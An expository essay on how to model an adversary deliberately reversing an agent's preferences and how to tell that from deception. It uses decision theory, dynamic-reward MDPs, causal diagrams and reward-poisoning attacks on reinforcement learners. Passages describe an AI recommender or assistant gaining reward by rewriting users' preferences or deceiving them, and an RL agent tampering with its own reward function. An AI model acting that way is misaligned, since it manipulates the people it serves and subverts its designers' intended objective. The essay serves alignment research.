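# Agents whose preferences are deliberately reversed by someone else: how to model the change and how to tell it from deception

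## What does it mean to change what an agent wants?

Decision theory explains people's choices by what they believe about the world and what they want from it, so an outsider can try to change a choice by changing either. A swindler selling a worthless mine changes the buyer's beliefs. A dealer who gets a customer hooked on heroin changes what the customer wants. The drug does this by acting on the nervous system, and the customer may know perfectly well what heroin is. Both victims end up doing what they would once have refused to do, and an observer who sees only the purchase may have trouble telling whether someone changed the buyer's beliefs or wants.

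The situation has three parties. The *agent* is the system whose choices need explaining. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, defines an agent as anything that can represent, evaluate and change its surroundings. This includes people and, on a generous reading, animals, firms and computer programs. The *adversary* is an outside party that deliberately changes the agent for its own ends. The *observer* sees how the agent behaves, and sometimes how it works inside, and wants to know what the adversary did.

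An adversary need not look like one. A recommender system trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change what its users like, according to Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, because predictable users make its job easier. (Whether such a system does anything "deliberately" is a fair question.)

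The word "manipulation" does little to distinguish changing what an agent wants from deceiving it. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as the deliberate change of preferences by an external party. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influence that bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and counts deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case. Two more specific terms are clearer. *Information manipulation* changes the agent's beliefs through false or selected evidence and leaves its fundamental preferences, a term that still needs defining, unchanged. *Preference alteration* changes the fundamental preferences directly and leaves the beliefs unchanged.

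### Beliefs, preferences and utilities

In decision theory, an agent believes each way the world might be with a probability between 0 and 1. A preference compares two things, as in "the agent prefers X to Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes preferences from concepts like "good" or "desired" because those evaluate one thing at a time.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe beliefs as being about what the world is like and preferences as being about what it ought to be like. Philosophers say the two have opposite directions of fit, meaning that a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, while a preference that doesn't match it is only unsatisfied. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, however, that researchers often use "preferences" to cover beliefs and knowledge too, so much of the work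 on preference manipulation is also about manipulating beliefs.

An older dispute is about whether preferences are mental states at all. Many economists have treated talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023), a short book on how decision theory should handle changing wants, takes the opposite view that a preference is a mental state that causes choices and so can explain them. Asking what an adversary changed makes most sense on this view. If preferences are only patterns of choice, two agents who would choose alike in every possible situation have the same preferences by definition, and an observer has nothing more to find out. For machines, plants and institutions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows only preferences reconstructed from choice. That restriction seems harder to defend for machines whose inner workings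 an observer can inspect.

If an agent can compare any two outcomes on a finite list, and its preferences never run in a circle, we can assign each outcome a number, called a *utility*, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the agent's preferences. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure their strength as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until they no longer care which they get. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

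The method presupposes a rule for valuing gambles, and the rule is *expected utility*. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

An agent that follows the standard theory chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Real people depart from this rule in well-known ways, but it is the simplest one to start from.

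### Fundamental and derived preferences

Strohmaier and Messerli offer their reader a choice of two lottery tickets, one in each hand. The reader has no reason to favor either and is indifferent, but then learns that the left ticket is this week's winner and now prefers it. The reader wanted a winning ticket all along and has only learned which one it is. The preference for the left ticket is *derived*, because it rests on another preference (for winning) together with a belief (that this ticket wins). A preference that does not rest on other preferences and beliefs in this way is *fundamental*.

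One way to identify an agent's fundamental preferences is to keep asking why they prefer something until they can only answer that they just like it better. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of preferring the smell of old books to that of Chanel No. 5. Happy hours with a second-hand children's book may have caused this preference, but it is not a conclusion drawn from them.

Agents differ in which of their preferences are basic. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it. Another wants to do good because he wants to obey God and thinks God commands him to do good. They act the same way until someone persuades them that God commands something other than good, and then she stops obeying God while he stops doing good.

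Only changes in fundamental preferences count as preference alteration. If an adversary convinces the ticket-holder that the winning ticket is in the right hand, the ticket-holder will reach for the right hand. This is information manipulation, though it may look like a new taste. But information can also alter a fundamental preference. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who no longer wants any company after a letter brings news of a loved one's death. The news is true, and the person does not infer from it that parties are worse than they had thought. The letter causes the change without giving a reason for it. An adversary could in principle do the same using only true statements, so an observer cannot tell preference alteration from information manipulation by asking whether the agent learned something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly distinguishes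 genuine value change from learning, because after value change the new preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the old ones.

Some philosophers doubt that there are any fundamental preferences. They say that even a liking for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs, and that nobody would want wealth if it drove others to murder. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that if every preference rested on further ones, the chain would have to be endless or circular. A finite mind cannot hold an endless chain, they argue, and a circle justifies nothing. It would be odd to prefer philosophy to finance because one prefers thought to money, and thought to money because one prefers philosophy to finance. Their reply works better against the endless chain than against the circle, since a web of attitudes that support each other is not obviously absurd. But even in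 such a web, they can still ask whether a given change began with a belief or with a desire, and this preserves most of what matters about preference alteration. A different school accepts fundamental tastes but denies that they ever change, a claim that depends on how much behaviour can show.

### The door

Suppose an agent stands in front of a closed door. Behind it is either B, an outcome the agent has always avoided, or a prize. B has utility −10, the prize has utility 5, and staying out is worth 0. The agent gives B a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the prize. Entering is then worth

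0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7

and the agent stays out.

An adversary wants it to go in. One option is to plant evidence, say a forged note from the last visitor, that brings the agent's probability for B down from 0.8 to 0.2. Entering is now worth

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2

and the agent enters. It dislikes B as much as it ever did and has merely come to think B unlikely.

The other option is to leave the agent's beliefs alone and raise the utility of B from −10 to 1.25. The agent still expects to find B, with probability 0.8, but entering is worth

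0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2

and again it enters.

| | Probability of B | Utility of B | Value of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | −10 | −7 | stays out |
| Information manipulation | 0.2 | −10 | 2 | enters |
| Preference alteration | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 | enters |

An observer at the door sees the same thing in both cases. Measuring how much the agent values going in would not help either, since that value is 2 in both. The figure of 1.25 makes the match exact, but the agent would also have gone in without an exact match. If its wants are left unchanged, any probability of B below one third is enough. Changing its wants doesn't always require raising the value of B above 0, since weakening the agent's aversion to B can sometimes be enough.

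### Why a flipped sign needs a baseline

Saying that the second adversary flipped B's utility from negative to positive is informative about the agent only once someone has fixed where zero lies. Utilities built from gambles are like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, in that differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. For example, −10 °C and 14 °F are the same temperature, though one number is negative and the other positive. Likewise, if we replace every utility u with a × u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, we predict exactly the same choices.

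Adding 12 to every utility in the door example puts B at 2, staying out at 12 and the prize at 17. Entering is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 17 = 5, which is less than 12, so the agent still stays out. Its preferences are the same, even though the outcome it avoids now has a positive utility. On this scale, the preference alteration raises B from 2 to 13.25. The agent now enters, because entering is worth 14 and staying out is worth 12, even though no utility has changed sign.

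Telling the adversary to "flip the sign of B" would have opposite effects on the two scales. On the first, B's value would change from −10 to 10, making B the agent's best option. On the second, it would change from 2 to −2, and the agent would avoid B even more than before.

The ranking survives every such change of scale. So one has to choose an outcome to compare B with. This is the *baseline*, the outcome of doing nothing, which here means staying out. A *preference reversal* is a preference alteration after which an outcome that once ranked below the baseline ranks above it. With u for the utilities before the change and u′ for those after it:

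u(B) < u(baseline) and u′(B) > u′(baseline)

In the example, B moves from below the baseline (−10 < 0) to above it (1.25 > 0), and the same holds on the shifted scale (2 < 12, then 13.25 > 12). Whether this counts as a reversal depends on the baseline. Compared with the prize, B shows no reversal, since it was worse before and is still worse. Psychologists use "preference reversal" for an unrelated anomaly, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

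Philosophers who define "good" and "bad" in terms of preference have also needed a comparison of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two definitions of a bad state of affairs: one that is worse than its own negation (1919), and one that is worse than something neutral (1966). The encyclopedia also names Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory as one that does require a natural zero, but that zero is the reference point from which people count gains and losses, so it is also a baseline.

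The statement that B rose "from −10 to 1.25" needs care, because two people's utilities have no common scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a holiday in Cardiff may be a dream come true for one person and the least bad option for another, even if both rank the same three holidays alike and accept the same gambles. Comparing the agent before and after the change raises much the same problem. The comparison works in the door example only because the model holds two other outcomes fixed, staying out at 0 and the prize at 5, which set the zero and the unit. Before the change, the agent is indifferent between staying out and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of B and a two-in-three chance of the prize. Afterwards, it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the prize and a three-in-four chance of staying out. If the adversary had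 also changed the value of the prize, we could still say whether B had crossed the baseline, but not how far it had moved.

### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

The door example separates beliefs from wants, as the statistician Leonard Savage did in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory has *states* of the world, which the agent cannot control; *outcomes*, which the agent cares about; and *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The agent has beliefs about states and desires for outcomes. In the door example, the states are "B is behind the door" and "the prize is behind the door", and the acts are entering and staying out.

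Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, they determine a unique probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes that is unique except for its zero and unit. In this model, an adversary who deceives the agent changes only P, while one who reverses its preferences among outcomes changes only u. Preferences among outcomes are fundamental, and preferences among acts are derived from P and u.

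This works neatly only if the outcomes are described in enough detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend, who likes lemonade more in hot weather than in cold. The outcome has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather", not just "lemonade". A modeller who leaves out the weather will mistake the effect of a new forecast for a change of taste.

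Savage's theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, objects that the agent must then rank acts it considers impossible, such as causing a nuclear war if it rains. The agent also can't have beliefs about its own acts, because acts are not among the states.

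The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), did away with the separate compartments. Everything the agent has an attitude to is a proposition, including "it will rain" and "I enter", and each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition is the average over the different ways in which it could come true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true:

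Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

If the agent enters, it could find either B or the prize behind the door, so the desirability of "I enter" is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7, the same as before. The agent can now also have attitudes to propositions about itself, for example that it will want B tomorrow.

The drawback is that a single desirability scale combines the effects of beliefs and wants. Each adversary raises the desirability of "I enter" from −7 to 2, and we can't tell from that change whether the agent's beliefs or wants changed. To recover the distinction, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz looks at possible worlds, which are propositions so specific that they can come true in only one way. The desirability of a possible world doesn't depend on probabilities, so the agent's "basic values" over worlds are independent of its beliefs. In these terms, a preference alteration is a change in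 basic values.

The seemingly natural zero of Jeffrey's scale moves with the agent's beliefs. Jeffrey gave desirability 0 to the tautology, the proposition that is true whatever happens, so that good news is positive and bad news negative. Suppose the agent is almost sure that somebody is about to push it through the door. The news that it will stay out, which is worth 0, is good if it expects B, which is worth −7, and bad if it expects the prize, which is worth 2. A change of belief alone can therefore change the sign of "I stay out".

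Jeffrey's framework also ties beliefs to preferences more loosely than Savage's does. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that underlies it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theorem allows the same preference ordering to fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices find this unwelcome. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this looseness is appropriate, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on a person's preferences to determine what that person believes.

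## How can the change be written as a formal model?

Savage's P and u describe an agent at a single moment, and they predict what it does only if it follows the expected-utility rule. An adversary acts over time and could interfere with the rule as well. The smallest adequate model therefore describes the agent at each time t by its beliefs Pₜ, its utilities uₜ over outcomes, and its *planner* Gₜ, the procedure that turns beliefs and utilities into behaviour. The planner's output is a *policy* πₜ, which fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet:

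πₜ = Gₜ(Pₜ, uₜ)

A textbook agent's planner picks whatever has the highest expected utility, but other planners can be hasty or perverse. The agent at the door faces only one situation, so its policy is either "enter" or "stay out".

The adversary acts between time 0 and time 1. It can plant evidence e, after which the agent updates its beliefs from P₀ to P₁ = P₀(· | e), or it can replace the agent's utility function u₀ with a function u₁ that the adversary chooses.

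The forged note shows how the evidence works. Suppose the agent thinks that a visitor who found the prize would leave a note about it with probability 0.8, and that a visitor who met B would leave the same note with probability 0.05, perhaps as a joke. On reading the note, the agent lowers its probability for B from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2

The agent reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about who writes the notes. If it had known that the adversary leaves this note whatever is behind the door, it would have learned nothing from the note and stayed at 0.8. Rewriting the utilities doesn't require such a mistake. If the adversary sets u₁(B) to 1.25, the agent can walk in even when it is right about everything in the room.

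### Pure and mixed changes

We can now say when a change is purely of one kind, by comparing the agent before and after.

| | Beliefs | Utilities | Planner | Value of entering afterwards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure information manipulation | P₁ ≠ P₀ | u₁ = u₀ | G₁ = G₀ | 2 | enters |
| Pure preference alteration | P₁ = P₀ | u₁ ≠ u₀ | G₁ = G₀ | 2 | enters |
| Override | P₁ = P₀ | u₁ = u₀ | G₁ ≠ G₀ | −7 | enters |

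Here u₁ = u₀ means that the two functions rank all gambles the same way, so changing only the zero point or unit of the utility scale doesn't count as a change in preferences.

In an *override*, the adversary replaces the agent's planner, for instance with one that returns "enter" whatever the beliefs and utilities are. The agent still expects B, dislikes it as much as before, and values entering at −7, but it enters anyway. A hijacked robot arm would be a simple case, and some compulsions may also be overrides.

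These conditions describe what happened to the agent, whatever tool the adversary used. A message that changes both P and u, like the letter about a loved one's death, doesn't produce a pure change of either kind.

The condition P₁ = P₀ should also be limited to beliefs about the world outside the agent, such as what is behind the door, and exclude the agent's beliefs about its own tastes. An agent that can observe itself will notice that it now likes B, which is a new belief. If the condition covered that belief, no self-aware agent could undergo a pure preference alteration.

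Many changes will affect both beliefs and preferences. Suppose the adversary lowers the probability of B to 0.5 and raises its utility to −4. Entering is then worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, and the agent enters. Entering would have been worth −2.5 with only the new probability and −2.2 with only the new utility, so the decision to enter required both the changed belief and the changed want.

### Changing rewards in a Markov decision process

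Researchers in AI usually model decisions over time as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. The reward function never changes, so a standard MDP has no room for an adversary who alters it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, removed this restriction. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* is the tuple

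⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where Θ is a set of parameters θ, each with its own reward function R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The transition function becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so an action can change the state of the world, the reward function, or both.

The actions in A belong to an AI system, and θ belongs to a person whom the system serves. We can fit the door into this framework by having the AI system decide each day whether to take the person through it. The system then has the adversary's role. The person evaluates what happens but doesn't act, and so has no planner. For the person to walk in unaided, we would have to build the walking into T, but then an override would also be part of T and the model would not represent it separately.

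Carroll and colleagues describe the parameter θ as the person's "cognitive state", which includes not only preferences but also beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. Suppose the states record only whether the person is inside or outside. The evaluation of going in then rises from −7 to 2 whether the adversary forged a note or rewrote the utility of B. Both adversaries change θ from the same old value to the same new one, so the model does not distinguish the two cases.

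We can distinguish the two cases by splitting θ into a pair (P, u) and defining the reward for going in as the expected utility of what is behind the door. If we write only the probability and utility of B, the forger changes θ from (0.8, −10) to (0.2, −10), while the other adversary changes it to (0.8, 1.25). A more detailed description of the states would also help somewhat. If the next state records that the person met B, a deceived person evaluates that transition at −10, and a person whose preferences were altered evaluates it at 1.25. But the person may also have beliefs about what B will lead to later, and those beliefs remain inside θ.

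Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a broad parameter, θ. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique infers from the person's feedback, and existing techniques don't separate wants from mistakes, so they might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The researchers agree that counting a change of belief as a change of reward would be strange, and they consider it important to model beliefs separately, but they doubt that anyone can disentangle the two completely. A broad θ is defensible for their own question, which is what an AI system should optimise when people change, but an observer can't use it to determine whether an adversary changed someone's preferences or their beliefs.

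The framework is more useful for describing why an AI system would become an adversary. Suppose designers train it on *real-time reward*, which scores each day by the person's θ on that day. Leaving an unaltered person outside scores 0. After the system has raised the utility of B to 1.25, each trip through the door scores 2, so over enough days the rewriting increases total reward. The forged note would also increase it, for as long as the person didn't find out what was in the room. If the designers score every day by the person's initial θ instead, each trip scores −7 and rewriting gains the system nothing. Sometimes no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have, as when a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous".

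The model can instead include θ in the state and keep a single reward function that depends on it, so that a change of preference is treated like any other change in the state. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle which θ should evaluate a step during which θ itself changes. An observer also still has to find out whether the part of the state that changed was a belief or a preference.

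### Giving preferences their own node

Causal diagrams make it easier to show where an adversary intervenes. In a *causal influence diagram*, round nodes stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for what the agent tries to maximise. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used these diagrams to study agents that interfere with their own rewards. They gave the reward function a node of its own, a parameter Θᴿₜ that can change at every step, so that the agent receives the reward R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ) in state Sₜ. Another parameter, Θᴿ*, stands for the reward function that the designers intended, and a third, Θᵀ, for how the world responds to actions. The probability

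P(Θᴿₜ₊₁ | Θᴿₜ, Θᴿ*, Sₜ, Aₜ)

describes how the reward function changes from one step to the next.

Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each of the two parameters is also a tile on the floor, and its value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. At the start the settings are wrong, so rocks earn a reward and diamonds a penalty. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the total reward it receives, will step on the diamond tile and then collect both rocks and diamonds. Diamonds were worth less than an empty goal area before the switch and are worth more after it, which looks like a preference reversal.

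Whether the tile changed the agent's fundamental preferences depends on how the agent judges the future. An agent that plans to step on the tile evidently wants the reward signal itself, and wants diamonds only as a means of getting it, so the tile changed a derived preference. The parameter is a better model of fundamental preference for an agent that judges the future by its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tampering depends on interpreting some part of the environment as the reward function, and that in a standard MDP one can't tell whether tampering has happened.

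In this example the agent changes itself. To add an adversary, we draw a second decision node with an arrow into Θᴿₜ₊₁. Whether the agent would try to block that arrow is a separate question, on which Everitt and colleagues have results. An arrow from the adversary to what the agent observes would represent deception. Everitt and colleagues also discuss tampering that leaves the reward function alone but feeds it false information about the state. At the door, the equivalent would be hanging a picture of the prize in front of the agent's camera. This is information manipulation, even though it affects how the agent evaluates the room, because the agent would still dislike B if it knew B was there.

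They assume that the reward parameter is *uninformative*, meaning that knowing it wouldn't help anyone predict how the world will respond to an action. This is close to what a pure preference alteration requires. When the diagram includes Θᵀ, they also require that Θᵀ and Θᴿₜ have no common cause. An adversary who can both rearrange the room and change the agent's preferences would be a common cause. An agent that suddenly liked B could then infer that someone had interfered and revise its beliefs about what was behind the door, in which case the adversary would have changed its beliefs by changing its preferences.

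### Giving the planner its own node

These diagrams still leave out the planner. Hammond, Fox and colleagues added it in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). They gave each ordinary variable in a game a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable gets its value. The mechanism of a chance event or a payoff is a parameter Θ, and the mechanism of a decision is a decision rule Π. A *rationality relation* specifies which decision rules an agent might adopt, given the other mechanisms.

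The door example has three ordinary variables: what is in the room (X), the agent's decision (D) and its payoff (U). Θ_X contains the probability of 0.8 for B, and Θ_U contains the utilities −10, 5 and 0. The rationality relation sets Π_D to the rule with the highest expected utility, which is "stay out". If the adversary changes Θ_U, the agent recalculates its rule and enters, which is a preference alteration. If the adversary instead sets Π_D to "enter" directly, the change is an override.

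The adversary could also replace the rationality relation. Hammond and colleagues allow irrational relations, such as one that makes an agent minimise its expected utility. Such an agent would go through the door with its original beliefs and utilities, because −7 is less than 0. They also allow relations that make an agent accept any option close enough to the best one. If the adversary made the agent accept anything within 7 units of the best, it might go in too.

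Deception is harder to represent because Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the parameters. They leave aside the complications of relaxing this assumption. Θ_X sets how likely B is, but nothing in the model separately represents how likely the agent *thinks* B is. Lowering Θ_X from 0.8 to 0.2 would mean that the adversary had really made B rarer and that the agent knew it.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) offers a partial workaround for this. Hammond and colleagues had already distinguished interventions that happen before the agents choose their policies from those that happen afterwards. The 2024 paper generalises the distinction so that each agent decides based only on the interventions it can see. We can then model a false belief as one that was true before a hidden intervention. We add the note as another variable, with a mechanism that makes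 visitors mostly honest. The adversary secretly replaces this mechanism with one that always produces a note about the prize. The agent interprets the note by the old mechanism and arrives at 0.2.

The timing of the change also matters. If the adversary raises the utility of B after the agent has settled on "stay out", the agent keeps to that policy and never acts on its new preference. An observer would see no change in behaviour, even though the agent's preferences had changed.

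### How a new preference affects the others

When one preference changes, others usually have to change with it. The value of entering depends on the value of finding B, and so does the value of anything that makes entering more likely. Richard Bradley has worked out rules for this within Jeffrey's framework, and his paper *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008) compares three sets of them. Under *classical conditioning*, an agent's preferences change only because it has gained information. *Jeffrey conditioning* also allows its prior beliefs to change. Only *generalised conditioning* allows its fundamental desires to change too, so it is the only one of the three that can describe an adversary who rewrites them.

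Generalised conditioning starts from a partition, a set of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on of which exactly one is true. For the door, these can be "I enter and find B", "I enter and find the prize" and "I stay out". Write P and V for the old probabilities and desirabilities, and Q and W for the new ones. In Strohmaier and Messerli's presentation, the change begins with the members of the partition, and two equations extend it to any other proposition X:

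Q(X) = Σ P(X | Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

W(X) = Σ [V(X | Aᵢ) + W(Aᵢ)] × Q(Aᵢ | X)

The term V(X | Aᵢ) is how much X would add if Aᵢ were already true. So the new desirability of X is an average over the ways X could come true, weighted by their new probabilities. The same equation covers both of the adversary's methods, since deception changes the weights and preference alteration changes the values W(Aᵢ).

When beliefs stay fixed, the second equation becomes much simpler. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, writes it as

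W(X) = V(X) + Σ [W(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ | X)

Each change in desirability carries over to X in proportion to how likely that possibility is, given X. If only the value of finding B changes, this gives

W(enter) = −7 + 0.8 × [W(B) + 10]

Raising B by one unit therefore raises the value of entering by 0.8. When the adversary raises B to 1.25, entering is worth −7 + 0.8 × 11.25 = 2, as before.

Strohmaier and Messerli note that these equations don't cover an agent that forms a preference where it had none, or one that becomes aware of a new option. Bradley handles an unsettled preference by modelling the agent as a group of "avatars" that disagree. An agent with no settled view of B might have one avatar that ranks B above staying out and another that ranks it below. An adversary who settles the agent's view removes one of these avatars. This is preference alteration but not reversal, because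 the agent as a whole had no preference to reverse.

Generalised conditioning can also lead from any combination of beliefs and preferences to any other, given a suitable partition, as Grüne-Yanoff points out. The equations keep an agent's attitudes consistent, but an observer can't use them to identify any change as impossible or even suspicious.

Bradley's rules also don't favour small changes over large ones. In Grüne-Yanoff's example, a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one, and then comes to prefer the Chinese one to the Afghan one. The Chinese restaurant could move to the top, the Afghan one could move to the bottom, or the whole order could reverse, and Bradley's rules allow all three. A rival approach by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson selects the new ordering that differs least from the old one. If we count the pairs of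 restaurants whose order changes, this approach rules out the full reversal, because it changes three pairs and the other two options change only two each.

### The cheapest way to change an agent's behaviour

An adversary has its own reason to keep the change small, because a small change is harder to notice. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, made this into an optimisation problem. Their victim is a reinforcement-learning agent that maximises its average reward ρ in an MDP. The attacker has a target policy π† that it wants the agent to follow, and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes this policy the best by a margin ε:

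minimise ‖R′ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

They then posed the same problem for an attacker who leaves the rewards alone and changes the dynamics, meaning where the agent's actions lead.

The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. But Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check policies that differ from the target in a single state. With four states and two actions, the attacker compares the target with 4 policies instead of 15.

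Changing the rewards turned out to be the easier attack. The problem is convex, which makes it quick to solve, and it always has a solution. The cost depends on how much worse the target policy was to begin with. For each state s and each action a that departs from the target, let χ(s, a) be the average reward the agent would gain by departing there, plus ε, divided by how often it would then be in that state (or 0 if the result is negative). The cheapest attack satisfies

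(α/2) × max χ ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖

where α measures how similar the consequences of different actions are across the environment.

Finding the best attack on the dynamics is a non-convex problem and may have no solution. If every state gives about the same reward, it makes little difference where the agent's actions lead, so changing the dynamics can't make the target policy better than the rest by the required margin. Rakhsha and colleagues tested attacks on the rewards and on the dynamics in a chain of four states, where the target policy was always to go right. Attacks on the rewards worked for every margin they tried, up to 1, while attacks on the dynamics became impossible above 0.85. With a hundred states, finding the best attack took less than a second for the rewards and more than two and a half minutes for the dynamics.

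The door shows the reason for this difference. To make entering better than staying out by a margin ε, an adversary who can change only the utility of B needs

0.8 × u′(B) + 0.2 × 5 ≥ ε, that is, u′(B) ≥ −1.25 + 1.25ε

and can satisfy this for any ε. An adversary who can change only the probability p of B needs

−10p + 5(1 − p) ≥ ε, that is, p ≤ (5 − ε)/15

and fails if ε is greater than 5, because entering can never be worth more than the best thing the agent might find. If the agent liked the prize less than staying out, no evidence about which of the two was in the room would get it through the door. A deceiver has to work with what the agent already wants. It could claim that the room contained something better still, but this too would have to be something the agent wanted. An adversary who rewrites utilities has no such limit.

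An attack on the dynamics does not always deceive the agent. Rakhsha and colleagues study two settings. In one, the agent plans with a corrupted description of its environment, so the attacker has deceived it if the real environment is unchanged. In the other, the agent learns by acting, and its actions really do lead where the attacker sends them, so it ends up with true beliefs about an environment that the attacker has altered.

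Attacks on the rewards are similarly ambiguous. If a learner must learn the reward function from feedback, we could say that it wanted reward all along. On that view, the attacker has misled it about which actions bring reward. Poisoning the rewards changes the agent's preferences only if the reward function defines what the agent wants, rather than merely providing evidence of what is worth wanting.

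The two costs are also in different units, so we can't say whether a change of 8.75 in utility is larger or smaller than a change of about 0.47 in probability. Rakhsha and colleagues note that an attacker who changes rewards and dynamics together needs some way of combining the costs. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020), the extended version of the paper, lets the attacker change both rewards and dynamics.

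Even among changes of utility, which one is smallest depends on which numbers the adversary has to overwrite. Against an agent that learns as it goes, Rakhsha and colleagues recommend leaving the rewards of the target policy alone and making every alternative worse. The attacker then has to alter a reward only when the agent strays, which happens less and less often. In the door example, this means lowering the value of staying out to just below −7, a smaller change than raising B by 8.75. But on a scale that keeps staying out at 0, the same change raises B to about −3 and the prize to about 12. The difference in size is real if the adversary is editing a table of rewards in a computer, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a person.

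### Weakened aversion

As the margin ε shrinks to nothing, the utility that B must have approaches −1.25. At exactly −1.25, entering is worth 0.8 × (−1.25) + 0.2 × 5 = 0 and the agent is indifferent. At −1, entering is worth 0.2, and the agent goes in. (That the earlier example of a reversal used +1.25 is a coincidence.)

This agent still prefers staying out to B, which now has a utility of −1, and it would stay outside if it knew for certain that B was behind the door. The adversary has only weakened its aversion enough for a one-in-five chance of the prize to outweigh it. Reversing the preference would have required raising B's utility by more than 10, and an adversary who only wants the agent inside has no reason to go beyond 8.75. Lowering the utility of staying out to just below −7 would also get the agent inside without a reversal, since B, left at −10, would still be worse than staying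 out. So an agent's starting to do what it used to refuse doesn't prove that its preference has reversed, even if we know that the adversary altered its preferences and left its beliefs and planner alone.

How much aversion can remain depends on how strongly the agent expects B. If p is its probability for B, it enters when

u(B) > −5 × (1 − p)/p

| Probability of B | Utility of B above which the agent enters |
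|---|---|
| 1/3 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −5 |
| 0.8 | −1.25 |
| 0.95 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0 |

The threshold rises to 0 only when the agent is certain of finding B. If such an agent enters and its planner still maximises expected utility, the agent must now prefer B to staying out.

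## How does it differ from manipulating information?

A deceiver has to lower the agent's probability for B from 0.8 to one third or less to get the agent to go through the door. The forged note did this easily because the agent trusted it. An agent that knows who supplies the evidence, and why, is much harder to persuade.

### The limit on honest evidence

Economists call this problem *Bayesian persuasion*. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far a sender can influence a perfectly rational receiver who knows that the sender is trying to do so. The sender chooses an investigation in advance and must report the result, whatever it is. The sender may not lie to, pay or threaten the receiver.

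"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally. She starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, so without evidence she acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Then 60% of defendants look guilty, and half of those are. The judge is just willing to convict at even odds, so she convicts everyone who looks guilty.

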